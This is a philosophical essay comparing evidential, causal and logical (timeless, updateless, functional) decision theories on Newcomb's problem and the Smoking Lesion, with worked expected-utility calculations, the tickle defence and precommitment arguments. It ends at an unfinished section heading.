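# Should logical decision theories agree with causal decision theory on the Smoking Lesion and similar one-agent problems?

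## How evidential, causal and logical decision theories compare acts

Most decision theories hold that an agent who is uncertain about the outcomes of her options should maximise expected utility, but they differ on how to calculate it. In philosophy, the main debate for the past half century has been between evidential decision theory (EDT), on which she should choose the act that is evidence for the best expected outcome, and causal decision theory (CDT), on which she should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. Logical decision theories are a third family, developed since 2009, largely on internet forums and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. They treat a choice as the output of the agent's decision procedure and take into account everything that depends on that output, whether or not the act causes it.

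Logical theories are best known for rejecting CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor. On the Smoking Lesion, where a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer, their defenders usually agree with CDT that one should smoke. The two problems look much alike, so it is not obvious that a theory can consistently reject CDT's answer to the first and accept its answer to the second. That depends on exactly how the theory compares acts.

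### Expected utility and independent states

To find the expected utility of an act, list the states the world might be in, multiply the utility of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the products:

EU(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ)

Here Cr stands for the agent's credences, or degrees of belief. The recipe goes wrong when the states depend on the act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She notes that she will either pass or fail, and that in each case she would rather have had some fun first. Not studying therefore "dominates" studying, meaning it is better in every state, so she decides not to study. She forgets that studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies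 and 20% confident if she does not, with utilities of 1 for a pass without fun, −8 for a failure without fun, 5 for a pass with fun and −2 for a failure with fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

So the states have to be independent of the acts, either probabilistically or causally, or else their probabilities have to vary with the acts. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning of the act would not change the probability of the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. Evidential theorists require the first kind of independence and causal theorists the second, and each camp accuses the other of the student's blunder. The distinction makes no difference in the student's case, where studying is evidence of a pass because it helps to cause one. The two requirements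 differ when an act correlates with something it does not cause.

### Conditioning and intervention

Correlations of that sort usually come from a common cause. The standard way to describe them is now with the graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which variables are points and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) introduces this approach with the example of a wet pavement. Someone who sees that the pavement is wet infers that it has probably rained, but someone who wets it with a bucket of water infers nothing about rain. The first person *conditions* on the wetness, and so revises her view of what might have caused it, while the second *intervenes* on it. To calculate the result of an intervention on a variable, one deletes the arrows that lead into it, sets it to the chosen value, recomputes the variables downstream of it,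 and leaves everything else as it was. Pearl writes this operation as do(x), and P(y | do(x)) in general differs from P(y | x).

The statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the difference in terms of a population. The conditional expectation E(U | A = a) is the average utility among people who actually perform a. The interventional expectation E(U | do(a)) is what the average utility would be if an outside force made everyone perform a. The two averages differ when a common cause affects both the act and the outcome (confounding). Sjölander rightly complains that decision theorists rarely make clear whether their expectations describe an agent's beliefs or the facts. The expectations below are the agent's own, and her beliefs about her situation are accurate unless a case stipulates otherwise.

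In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people fond of grapes and also liable to burst into flames, while the grapes themselves are harmless. Suppose that half the population carries the gene, that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers eat grapes, and that 20% of carriers and no one else catch fire. (These numbers are illustrative and are not Yudkowsky's.) Then 90% of grape-eaters are carriers, so the chance of catching fire is 18% given that someone eats grapes and 2% given that she abstains. Under an intervention the chance is 10% either way, because making people eat grapes or preventing them from doing so doesn't change who carries the gene.

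Now tell the agent that she carries the gene. Her chance of catching fire is 20% whether or not she eats grapes, and conditioning gives the same result as intervening. Her knowledge of the gene *screens off* the fire from the grapes: given that fact, neither is evidence about the other. In symbols,

P(grapes, fire | gene) = P(grapes | gene) · P(fire | gene)

Screening off matters to EDT because whether an act is evidence of anything depends on what the agent already knows. The tickle defence of EDT relies on this, treating the agent's felt urge as the fact that does the screening. Screening off also matters to logical theories, but for a different reason, which the calculators below illustrate.

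### The three rules

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the fullest statement of a logical theory, present EDT, CDT and their own proposal as three ways of filling one gap. All expected utility theories weigh outcomes by how probable they are in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. The theories disagree about how to construct the scenario. Write V for the value of the outcome. Then:

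- EDT recommends the act a with the highest E[V | a]. The agent conditions her beliefs on the act.
- CDT recommends the act a with the highest E[V | do(a)]. She sets the act by hand and updates only what the act causes.
- Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the act a with the highest E[V | do(FDT = a)]. She sets by hand the output of the decision function she is running, and updates whatever depends on that output.

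To apply EDT, an agent needs only a probability distribution. She ignores any act to which she gives probability zero, because she cannot condition on it. CDT also requires a causal graph, and FDT requires that graph to include a variable for the output of a mathematical function. This variable, written in full as FDT(P, G, x), is the result of running the FDT procedure on the agent's probabilities P, graph G and observations x. She can include the variable in her model before she knows its value, just as she can wonder what 6288 + 1048 is before she adds it up.

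Causal and functional decision theorists both object to evaluating an act by conditioning on it. Suppose an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. On learning that she had picked up the $1, one would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were simply to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she should choose by the counterfactual rather than the guess, and CDT's defenders agree, though the two sides differ over which counterfactuals count.

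### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. She has already left, and the agent can now take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

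An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as news about the prediction. Given that she one-boxes, the chance that box B is full is 99%, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes the chance is 1%, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for EDT's value of one-boxing. This is an arithmetical slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000, the amount they print for FDT.)

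An agent who follows CDT notes that nothing she does now can change the contents of box B, so she holds fixed her credence p that it is full while she compares the acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent will usually find box B empty and get $1,000.

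FDT gives the same figures as EDT, but the agent reaches them by intervening on the output of her decision function. She considers what would be true if the function output "one box". The prediction depends on that same function, so box B would then be 99% likely to be full. If the function output "two boxes", box B would be 99% likely to be empty.

| Rule | Chance that box B is full, if one box / if two | Value of one box | Value of two boxes | Choice |
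|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| CDT | p / p | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | two boxes |
| FDT | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |

EDT and FDT would favour one box even if the predictor were much less accurate. With these prizes, her accuracy only has to exceed 50.05%, provided that it is the same for both choices and, for FDT, that it comes from her modelling the agent's decision function.

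The textbook chapter sets out an argument that causal theorists give for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend helped the predictor prepare the boxes, knows what is in box B, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she might as well take both boxes without waiting for the signal. Evidential and functional theorists both reject this conclusion, but the functional theorist needs more than the correlation between choice and prediction to justify doing so, because she means to disregard an equally strong correlation in the Smoking Lesion.

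### Subjunctive dependence

She appeals to *subjunctive dependence*, the relation between things that would differ if a given function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one screen can be nearly sure that the other shows it too, although neither calculator affects the other. The match doesn't depend on a common cause in the history of their manufacture, because calculators built by distant aliens who had invented arithmetic independently would also show 7336. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the version of the theory published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that implementations of the same function have identical results for logical rather than causal reasons, and that this holds even counterfactually.

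Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. When a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. But if her calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo, the correlation between their colors is merely statistical. FDT ignores this correlation because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

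Yudkowsky had used a similar pair of calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, to argue that ordinary causal graphs are incomplete. Both are about to compute 678 × 987. An observer has inspected them down to the transistors and knows that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, but she has not worked out which. For either screen, she would bet at even odds on either number. She would not pay even ten cents for a bet that pays $100 if the Mongolian screen shows 669186 and the Neptunian one shows 669168. If the machines were rolling dice, full knowledge of the physical set-up at both places would make the two results independent for her. The calculators' results stay correlated because she is missing a mathematical fact, not a physical one. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the abstract result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. The variable is meant to represent the agent's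 uncertainty correctly, and he denies that it commits him to numbers physically moving pixels.

Newcomb's predictor fits the pattern if she makes her prediction by modelling how the agent reasons. She is then, in effect, running a second copy of the agent's decision function, and its output matches the agent's to the extent that the model is good. Yudkowsky and Soares use this point to answer the argument from dominance. They say that imagining the agent taking two boxes while the prediction stays fixed is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so an appeal to dominance cannot settle which way is right. This reply seems correct, but it gives the causal theorist no reason to prefer FDT's hypotheticals to her own.

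It also depends heavily on how the predictor is supposed to work. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor may use facts such as the agent's age, sex and education. A predictor who used only those facts would not be computing anything like the agent's decision function, so the case for an arrow from the function to the prediction would fail, however accurate her predictions were.

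### Timeless, updateless and functional theories

Three theories count as logical decision theories here, and they are interchangeable in most of the cases below. They differ in what they take the agent to be choosing and in how she treats her observations.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in a 2010 paper, extends Pearl's graphs. The agent represents her own decision as the result of an abstract computation and intervenes on that result. A forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summarizes the theory as one instruction: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent also conditions on the known starting state of her computation, to screen off the influences that set it up. She then revises no belief about anything upstream of the output, physical or logical, as *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular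 Decision Theory* explains. So if a lesion or gene helped shape how she reasons, it is upstream, and her estimate of whether she has it stays the same whichever output she considers.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009 and which does not yet use the name. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an algorithm that knows its own source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. In the theory that grew out of this, the agent looks for the best policy, a mapping from possible observations to actions, and she judges policies by the beliefs she had before observing anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a search over mappings f for the one that maximises

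EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E)

where M(f, E) is the weight that a course of events E receives on the supposition that the algorithm implements f. Only when the search is over does the agent look up what the winning mapping prescribes for the input she has in fact received. Dai's original formulation differs from TDT in another respect as well: its agent conditions on the hypothesis that her code implements a given mapping, where a TDT agent intervenes. Conditioning allows the hypothesis to count as evidence about whatever produced the code. Intervening does not.

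In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) described policy selection and logical counterfactuals (suppositions about what would be so if a computation came out differently) as two promising recent ideas, and FDT combines them. It keeps TDT's intervention on a logical variable and, like UDT, does not update on observations in the usual way. A CDT agent conditions on what she sees. An FDT agent instead switches from intervening on the function's output for her old input to intervening on its output for the new one. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would prefer their agents to choose among policies, but that they speak of acts because the difference does not affect the problems they treat.

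A variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows the effect of FDT's refusal to update on what the agent sees. The predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent will take only B on seeing it full. Once the agent sees that B is full, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent still considers what the predictor would have done if the agent's procedure for responding to a full box had given a different output. If the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty, she calculates that one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes only box B. Many people find this absurd. If it is, the reason is that FDT ignores an observation, which has little to do with how it treats common causes.

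### When the three rules agree

Much of the time none of this makes any difference. Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition under which all three rules give the same verdict: the act causes everything that correlates with it, with the possible exception of the output of the decision function, on which the act may depend. Then

E[V | a] = E[V | do(a)] = E[V | do(FDT = a)]

The example of the student and her exam satisfies the condition, but Newcomb's problem violates it because the act correlates with the prediction without causing it.

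The Smoking Lesion also violates this condition, even though it involves no predictor, so the condition cannot guarantee that FDT and CDT agree there. A weaker condition, which follows from the same equations, would guarantee it. CDT and FDT give each act the same value whenever the decision function's output determines the act and affects the outcome only through the act. Correlations with a third factor can be arbitrarily strong, provided that factor does not depend on the function's output.

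An FDT agent uses her graph to tell what depends on the output of her decision algorithm, but the theory does not tell her how to draw the graph. Pearl has an account of how to recover causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no comparable method exists for subjunctive dependence, and they call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the gap is more serious than they think. On his reading, an FDT agent evaluates an act by supposing that FDT outputs it, rather than that she performs it. For every act except the one FDT actually outputs, this supposition is a mathematical falsehood. If everything that follows from a mathematical falsehood would be true on supposing it, then every claim would be true, including that a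 box is full and that it is empty. Schwarz wonders why the agent should not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses the act, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to worries of this sort that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. This reply is less reassuring when the arrow itself is in dispute than it is in Newcomb's problem, where nearly everyone who accepts the idea of subjunctive dependence would draw the same arrow.

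Such disputes also arise in *one-agent problems*, in which nobody copies, simulates or predicts the agent's decision. The Smoking Lesion is one of these. It belongs to a class that philosophers call Medical Newcomb problems, in which a physical common cause links the act to the outcome. In a one-agent problem, the decision function seems to run only in the agent, so its output determines only her act, and FDT ought to recommend whatever CDT does. This is the usual reason for expecting logical theories to recommend smoking. But the gene might affect how the agent reasons, and not just her fondness for cigarettes. It is then much less clear that the gene and the output of her decision procedure can vary separately in her hypotheticals. If they can, so that the agreement with CDT is general, it will extend to one-agent problems in which CDT's own advice looks mistaken. The question is whether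 proponents of logical theories should accept this consequence, or whether those theories provide their own grounds for disagreeing with CDT.

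## The Smoking Lesion

The Smoking Lesion is the standard example of an act that is evidence of a bad outcome but does not cause it. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is deciding whether to smoke in an imaginary world where smoking correlates with a fatal lung cancer only because of an arterial lesion. The lesion makes people love smoking and causes lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get lung cancer. The agent knows all this but cannot observe or control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her even if she dies soon afterwards, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

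Yudkowsky and Soares credit the case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose book *Causal Necessity* appeared in 1980. Gibbard and Harper had already described a case with the same structure in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), whose argument they had circulated as a discussion paper in January 1976. In their case, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He has read that uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and also tend to lose their thrones, but that their ignoble bearing, not their injustice, provokes the revolts. Solomon does not know whether he is charismatic, so this unjust act would be a bad sign for his reign without endangering it.

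In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky kept the name "Solomon's problem" but replaced the king with a gene that makes people both chew gum and develop throat abscesses. One advantage of this version is that readers do not have to forget that real cigarettes cause cancer. Another is that chewing gum gives everyone some protection against the abscesses, so it reduces the risk it is evidence of, while smoking in the standard case only gives pleasure. Someone who gives up gum because gum-chewers die young makes her own early death slightly more likely.

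### What each rule recommends

The figures of 99% and 1% connect the lesion to cancer. EDT also needs to know how strongly the act indicates the lesion, and the statement of the problem leaves this open. Suppose that the agent's credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she refrains. If she smokes, her chance of cancer is then

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794

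and if she refrains it is

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206.

Smoking is therefore worth 0.206 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $207,000, and refraining is worth 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000. An agent who follows EDT refrains. She sees refraining as a sign that she doesn't have the lesion, not as a way to get rid of it.

With these stakes, EDT recommends refraining whenever smoking raises the probability of the lesion by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model, smoking is a perfect indicator of the lesion, and EDT values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000. It assigned the same values to two-boxing and one-boxing, respectively, in Newcomb's problem.

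An agent who follows CDT holds her credence in the lesion fixed, since smoking does not cause the lesion. If she thinks she is as likely to smoke as to refrain, the figures above make that credence 0.5, and her chance of cancer is 50% whatever she does. Refraining is then worth $500,000 and smoking $501,000. A different credence would change both values by the same amount, so smoking is always worth $1,000 more. In the simplest model of the case, FDT gives the same figures.

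| Rule | Chance of escaping cancer, if she smokes / refrains | Value of smoking | Value of refraining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 20.6% / 79.4% | $207,000 | $794,000 | refrain |
| CDT | 50% / 50% | $501,000 | $500,000 | smoke |
| FDT | 50% / 50% | $501,000 | $500,000 | smoke |

Most philosophers who discuss the case think that EDT gets it wrong. Pruss (2025), in *An odd decision theory*, gives an example in which a gene causes a horrible death and also makes people very likely to choose ice cream flavour A over flavour B. EDT then recommends always choosing B, however much nicer A is. Pruss calls this absurd because the choice of flavour has no effect on anyone's genes. Some defenders of EDT deny that it gives this advice to an agent who can feel her own cravings. Others accept the advice. For example, a 2017 forum post, *Did EDT get it right all along?*, argues that an agent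 who can still give herself good news should do so. Logical decision theorists agree with Pruss, but for a different reason.

### Why an FDT agent smokes

An FDT agent asks what in her situation depends on the output of her decision function. Her act depends on it, but the lesion does not, because the lesion is a physical condition that neither copies nor models her reasoning. The cancer depends only on the lesion and on luck, so its probability is the same whether she supposes that her function outputs "smoke" or "refrain". The only difference in payoff is the $1,000, so she smokes.

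In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the prediction changes with the act because the predictor models how the agent decides. In the Smoking Lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "the cancer is not evaluating the agent's future decisions". They regard the correlation between smoking and cancer as merely statistical, like the shared color of two calculators.

Their formal treatment is more complicated, because they have to specify how the lesion influences the choice. They suppose that it does so through the agent's preferences. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at −$1. Her preferences are among the inputs to her decision function, so she is running one of two functions, and she cannot tell which. Take the case where she is in fact running the function of someone who loves smoking. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and q her probability that the other function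 would output "smoke". Her two hypotheticals are worth

smoke: p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + q·$1,000)

refrain: p·$10,000 + (1 − p)($990,000 + q·$1,000)

The difference is p × $1,000, which is positive whenever p is above zero, and p is the same in both lines. The difference is less than the $1,000 that a CDT agent expects to gain, because the output under consideration controls what the agent does only if she has the lesion.

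FDT agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke in the Smoking Lesion, but for a different reason. A CDT agent smokes because her act does not cause cancer, just as she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because her act does not fill them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she can reuse her causal graph for Newcomb's problem in the lesion case by renaming the variables. An FDT agent has to draw a new graph, without the arrow from her decision function to whatever determines whether she gets $1,000,000. She smokes because nothing in the causal chain leading to the cancer runs or represents her decision procedure, a fact that doesn't matter to CDT. If something in that chain did, she might refrain, while the CDT agent would still smoke.

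Strictly speaking, Schwarz's objection to FDT's hypotheticals applies to the lesion as much as to the predictor. The agent assumes that the lesion stays fixed, which is why her graph has no arrow to it from her decision function. That assumption is very natural when the supposition concerns an abstract function and the lesion is damaged tissue. It would be less natural if she supposed instead, as Schwarz suggests, that she is the kind of person who chooses to smoke. The lesion makes people that kind of person, so anyone who adopted his proposal would still have to say whether the lesion stays fixed under that supposition.

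### Can one consistently take one box and smoke?

Gibbard and Harper held that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, as CDT recommends, or take one box and refrain from smoking, as EDT recommends. In each problem, a background process that her act does not affect settles whether she gets $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take a further $1,000. Causal theorists have used this parallel to argue for two-boxing. They say that refraining from smoking is plainly irrational and that taking one box is the same mistake. One-boxers tend to end up richer, but on this view only because the predictor rewards irrational people.

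Gibbard and Harper's claim that consistency requires treating the two problems alike is clearly correct for theories like EDT and CDT. If we replace "two boxes" with "smoke", "one box" with "refrain" and "box B is empty" with "the agent dies", the probabilities, payoffs and causal graph of Newcomb's problem become those of the Smoking Lesion. A theory that uses only this information can't treat the two problems differently. FDT can, because it also uses the pattern of subjunctive dependence. So Gibbard and Harper's argument shows that one-boxing smokers must explain why a difference that is neither probabilistic nor causal should matter to a rational choice, but it doesn't show that they are inconsistent.

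The forum post *Counterfactuals* makes the Smoking Lesion as similar as possible to Newcomb's problem. Everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, nobody without it smokes or gets cancer, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs. The lesion lies outside the part of the brain that makes decisions and affects that part through hormones. Anyone who smokes or takes two boxes then has a small gain and a big loss.

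This version is awkward for FDT. FDT's defenders object that a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem imagines taking both boxes and finding the million, which never happens with a perfect predictor. But an FDT agent facing the perfect lesion imagines smoking with some chance of staying healthy, which never happens either. Her best reply is that the two impossibilities differ in kind. A healthy smoker would be an exception to a biological regularity, while a prediction that failed to match the act would mean that one function had returned two outputs for the same input. She is willing to imagine only the first. This distinction seems principled, but a causal theorist will say that it is the wrong one, since all that matters to a causal theorist is what she can bring about.

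### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky (2010) argues that Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion differ even by CDT's own standards. In his argument, a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. The first would force her to take one box, and takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction. The second would force her to refrain from smoking, and takes effect before any cancer has spread. The agent wants the first commitment but not the second. Without the first, she expects to take both boxes and expects that the predictor will probably have foreseen this, so her expected payoff is $11,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate. With it, her expected payoff is $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to be bound. The second would cost her the $1,000 she gets from smoking without improving her health, so she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problems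 "must be different in a decision-relevant manner".

Causal theorists do not dispute the premises. In an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky remarked that they already favour committing to one box in advance, because the commitment directly causes the predictor to fill box B. This explanation is entirely causal, since the commitment comes before the prediction and influences it, whereas no commitment about smoking, however early, influences who has the lesion. A CDT agent can say all of this without changing her view of the choice she faces once the boxes are in front of her.

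Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher Simon Burgess for the CDT agent's attitude to the two commitments, but he reaches a different conclusion from theirs. In *The Newcomb problem*, Burgess (2004) analyses Newcomb's problem as a common cause problem, which puts it in the same class as the Smoking Lesion. He divides the problem into two stages. Before the predictor has gathered information about the agent, the agent can still influence what goes into the opaque box and should commit herself to taking only that box. Afterwards she can no longer influence the contents, and the evidence she actually has "unequivocally supports two-boxing".

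Burgess's later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), compares this to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay someone for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so she has a reason to form the intention but no reason to carry it out. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, likewise thinks it uncontroversial that someone who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to one box if she can. He adds that this would turn her later self into an automaton, so she would take one box without having decided to.

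Getting from the commitment to the choice requires the further principle that if it would have been rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform the act without having been bound. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this principle and use it elsewhere in their paper. CDT's defenders reject it, so the test cannot persuade them to take one box. The test does weaken their argument from analogy, because it identifies a difference between one-boxing and refraining from smoking, and a causal theorist who argues from one to the other has to explain why that difference is irrelevant by the time of the choice. Burgess has such an explanation, so the test shows very little that CDT does not already assume.

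Schwarz also considers whether an agent should bind herself as a general precaution, before she has heard of any predictor. He replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone who faces the demon takes both boxes, but those who have bound themselves to one-boxing in the ordinary problem get $1,000, and the rest get $1,001,000. An agent who doesn't know which of the two situations is more likely can't tell which disposition will serve her better. One of Schwarz's readers answered that in ordinary life many people reward those they judge trustworthy, and very few predictors are like the demon. That may well be right, but how common each kind of predictor is doesn't help settle what to do when facing one.

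The test is not a reliable guide to what FDT recommends. Suppose that the predictor scanned the agent years ago and the agent learns of it only now. A binding commitment can no longer affect the prediction, so a CDT agent has no use for one in either problem, yet an FDT agent still takes one box as long as the scan captured how she decides. Now suppose instead that the predictor knows nothing about anyone's reasoning and only looks up whether they have signed a contract to take one box. A CDT agent would sign, although nothing in the predictor's method resembles the agent's decision function. The test therefore suggests that subjunctive dependence is absent from the first case and present in the second, when the reverse is true. Another forum post, *preferences:decision theory :: data:code*, accepts that Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem differ but denies that the usefulness of precommitment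 is the fundamental reason. It seems correct on this point. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on her decision function, and the test is at best a rough indication of that.

### Discarding the correlation

In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), an early account of UDT, the pseudonymous forum writer AlephNeil justifies smoking in another way. He reduces the theory to one instruction: choose the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. He draws each problem as a tree in which the player chooses some branches, nature picks some at random, and some depend on the player's strategy because another party can see it in advance. Newcomb's predictor belongs at a branching point of this last kind. The lesion seems at first to belong at one too, since it also matches the player's choice before she makes it.

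AlephNeil denies this because he thinks influence runs in opposite directions in the two cases. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor inspects the player's source code but does not write it. The lesion makes people smoke without changing what they value, and he takes this to mean that it has written part of their code before they have any control over it. He says an agent who follows UDT wants to "wipe the slate clean" before deciding what code to write. She therefore "throws away the supposed correlation" between lesion and decision, treats the lesion as a chance event unrelated to her strategy, and smokes.

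One commenter praised AlephNeil's account but thought that reframing the lesion to get the right answer "seems like cheating". The objection has some merit. The answer depends on whether the lesion belongs at a branch that nature picks or at one that depends on the player's strategy, and the instruction to maximise unconditional expected utility does not determine which. AlephNeil's classification does not follow from Dai's original version of the theory either. Dai's agent conditions on a hypothesis about her code, so if the lesion helped to write that code, she would keep the correlation that AlephNeil discards. AlephNeil's account gets the agent to smoke by adding an assumption about which influences on her code she may ignore.

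*Did EDT get it right all along?* contains a more direct objection. Suppose that an agent does overwrite whatever the lesion put in her code. Physical causes determined that she would do so, and those causes can correlate with the lesion, so she isn't justified in assuming that she has escaped its influence. A TDT or FDT agent is less exposed to this objection because she doesn't have to assume this. She can still believe in the correlation, and even regard her own smoking as bad news once she has smoked, but she doesn't use the correlation when she compares her options.

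AlephNeil's lesion also differs from the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Their lesion changes what the agent wants but not how she decides, so she can easily suppose that her decision function has a different output while the lesion stays the same. AlephNeil's lesion interferes with how she decides and leaves her wants unchanged, so she has much less reason to be confident that her decision function's output can vary independently of the lesion.

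## A felt urge and a cosmic ray

The lesion in the Smoking Lesion is hidden, but it works by making people love smoking, and people usually know what they love. The best-known defense of EDT relies on this. If an agent can tell that she craves a cigarette, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT gives her no reason to refrain. If this defense works, EDT and CDT both recommend smoking, and an FDT agent who smokes agrees with both.

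### When the agent can feel the urge

Suppose that the lesion affects smoking only by producing an urge, and that everyone who has the urge can feel it. Of 1,600 people, half have the lesion. The urge comes to 90% of the people with the lesion and, for other reasons, to 10% of those without it. Seven in eight people who feel the urge smoke. So does one in eight of those who don't, perhaps to be sociable. Neither proportion depends on the lesion. (These numbers are illustrative.)

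| | With the lesion | Without it | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 630 | 70 | 90% |
| Urge, refrains | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| No urge, smokes | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| No urge, refrains | 70 | 630 | 10% |
| All smokers | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| All refrainers | 160 | 640 | 20% |

An observer who knows only whether someone smokes should be 80% confident that she has the lesion if she smokes, and 20% confident if she doesn't. With those credences, EDT recommended refraining by a wide margin. But the agent also knows whether she feels the urge. If she does, her chance of having the lesion is 90% whether she smokes or not.

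Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, derives the general result. Among people with the urge, those who have the lesion are as likely to smoke as those who don't (seven in eight, in the table):

P(smoke | urge, lesion) = P(smoke | urge, no lesion)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so among people with the urge, smokers are as likely as refrainers to have the lesion (nine in ten):

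P(lesion | urge, smoke) = P(lesion | urge, refrain)

Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion, so now it is evidence of neither. Her chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so EDT recommends smoking. A CDT agent who feels the urge calculates the same figures. An FDT agent treats the urge as an input to her decision function. No output for that input would change who has the lesion, so she smokes too.

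This is the tickle defence of EDT, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes it in terms of causal graphs. The tickle lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so conditioning on it has the same effect as conditioning on the gene. In his view, evidential theorists who argue this way are imitating CDT by choosing the right variables to hold fixed. That seems unfair to the defence in this simple form, because EDT already requires an agent to condition on everything she knows, and she knows about her urge even without a causal graph.

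In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) doubts that tickles explain why nearly everyone thinks one should smoke. He suggests that people apply CDT intuitively and that evidential theorists find a non-causal justification afterwards. He may be right about the psychology. But if the agent can feel the urge, FDT's agreement with CDT is no evidence for either theory over EDT.

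The defence lets EDT recommend both smoking and taking one box, the combination that logical theorists want. Someone in Newcomb's problem who notices that she is drawn to one box can still change her mind, and a predictor who is 99% accurate about final choices will usually have foreseen the change. Her choice therefore remains evidence about the box after she has noticed her inclination. In the Smoking Lesion, once she has noticed her urge, smoking is no longer evidence about the lesion. Because the two problems no longer have the same probabilities, she can consistently treat them differently.

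### Knowing one's own beliefs and desires

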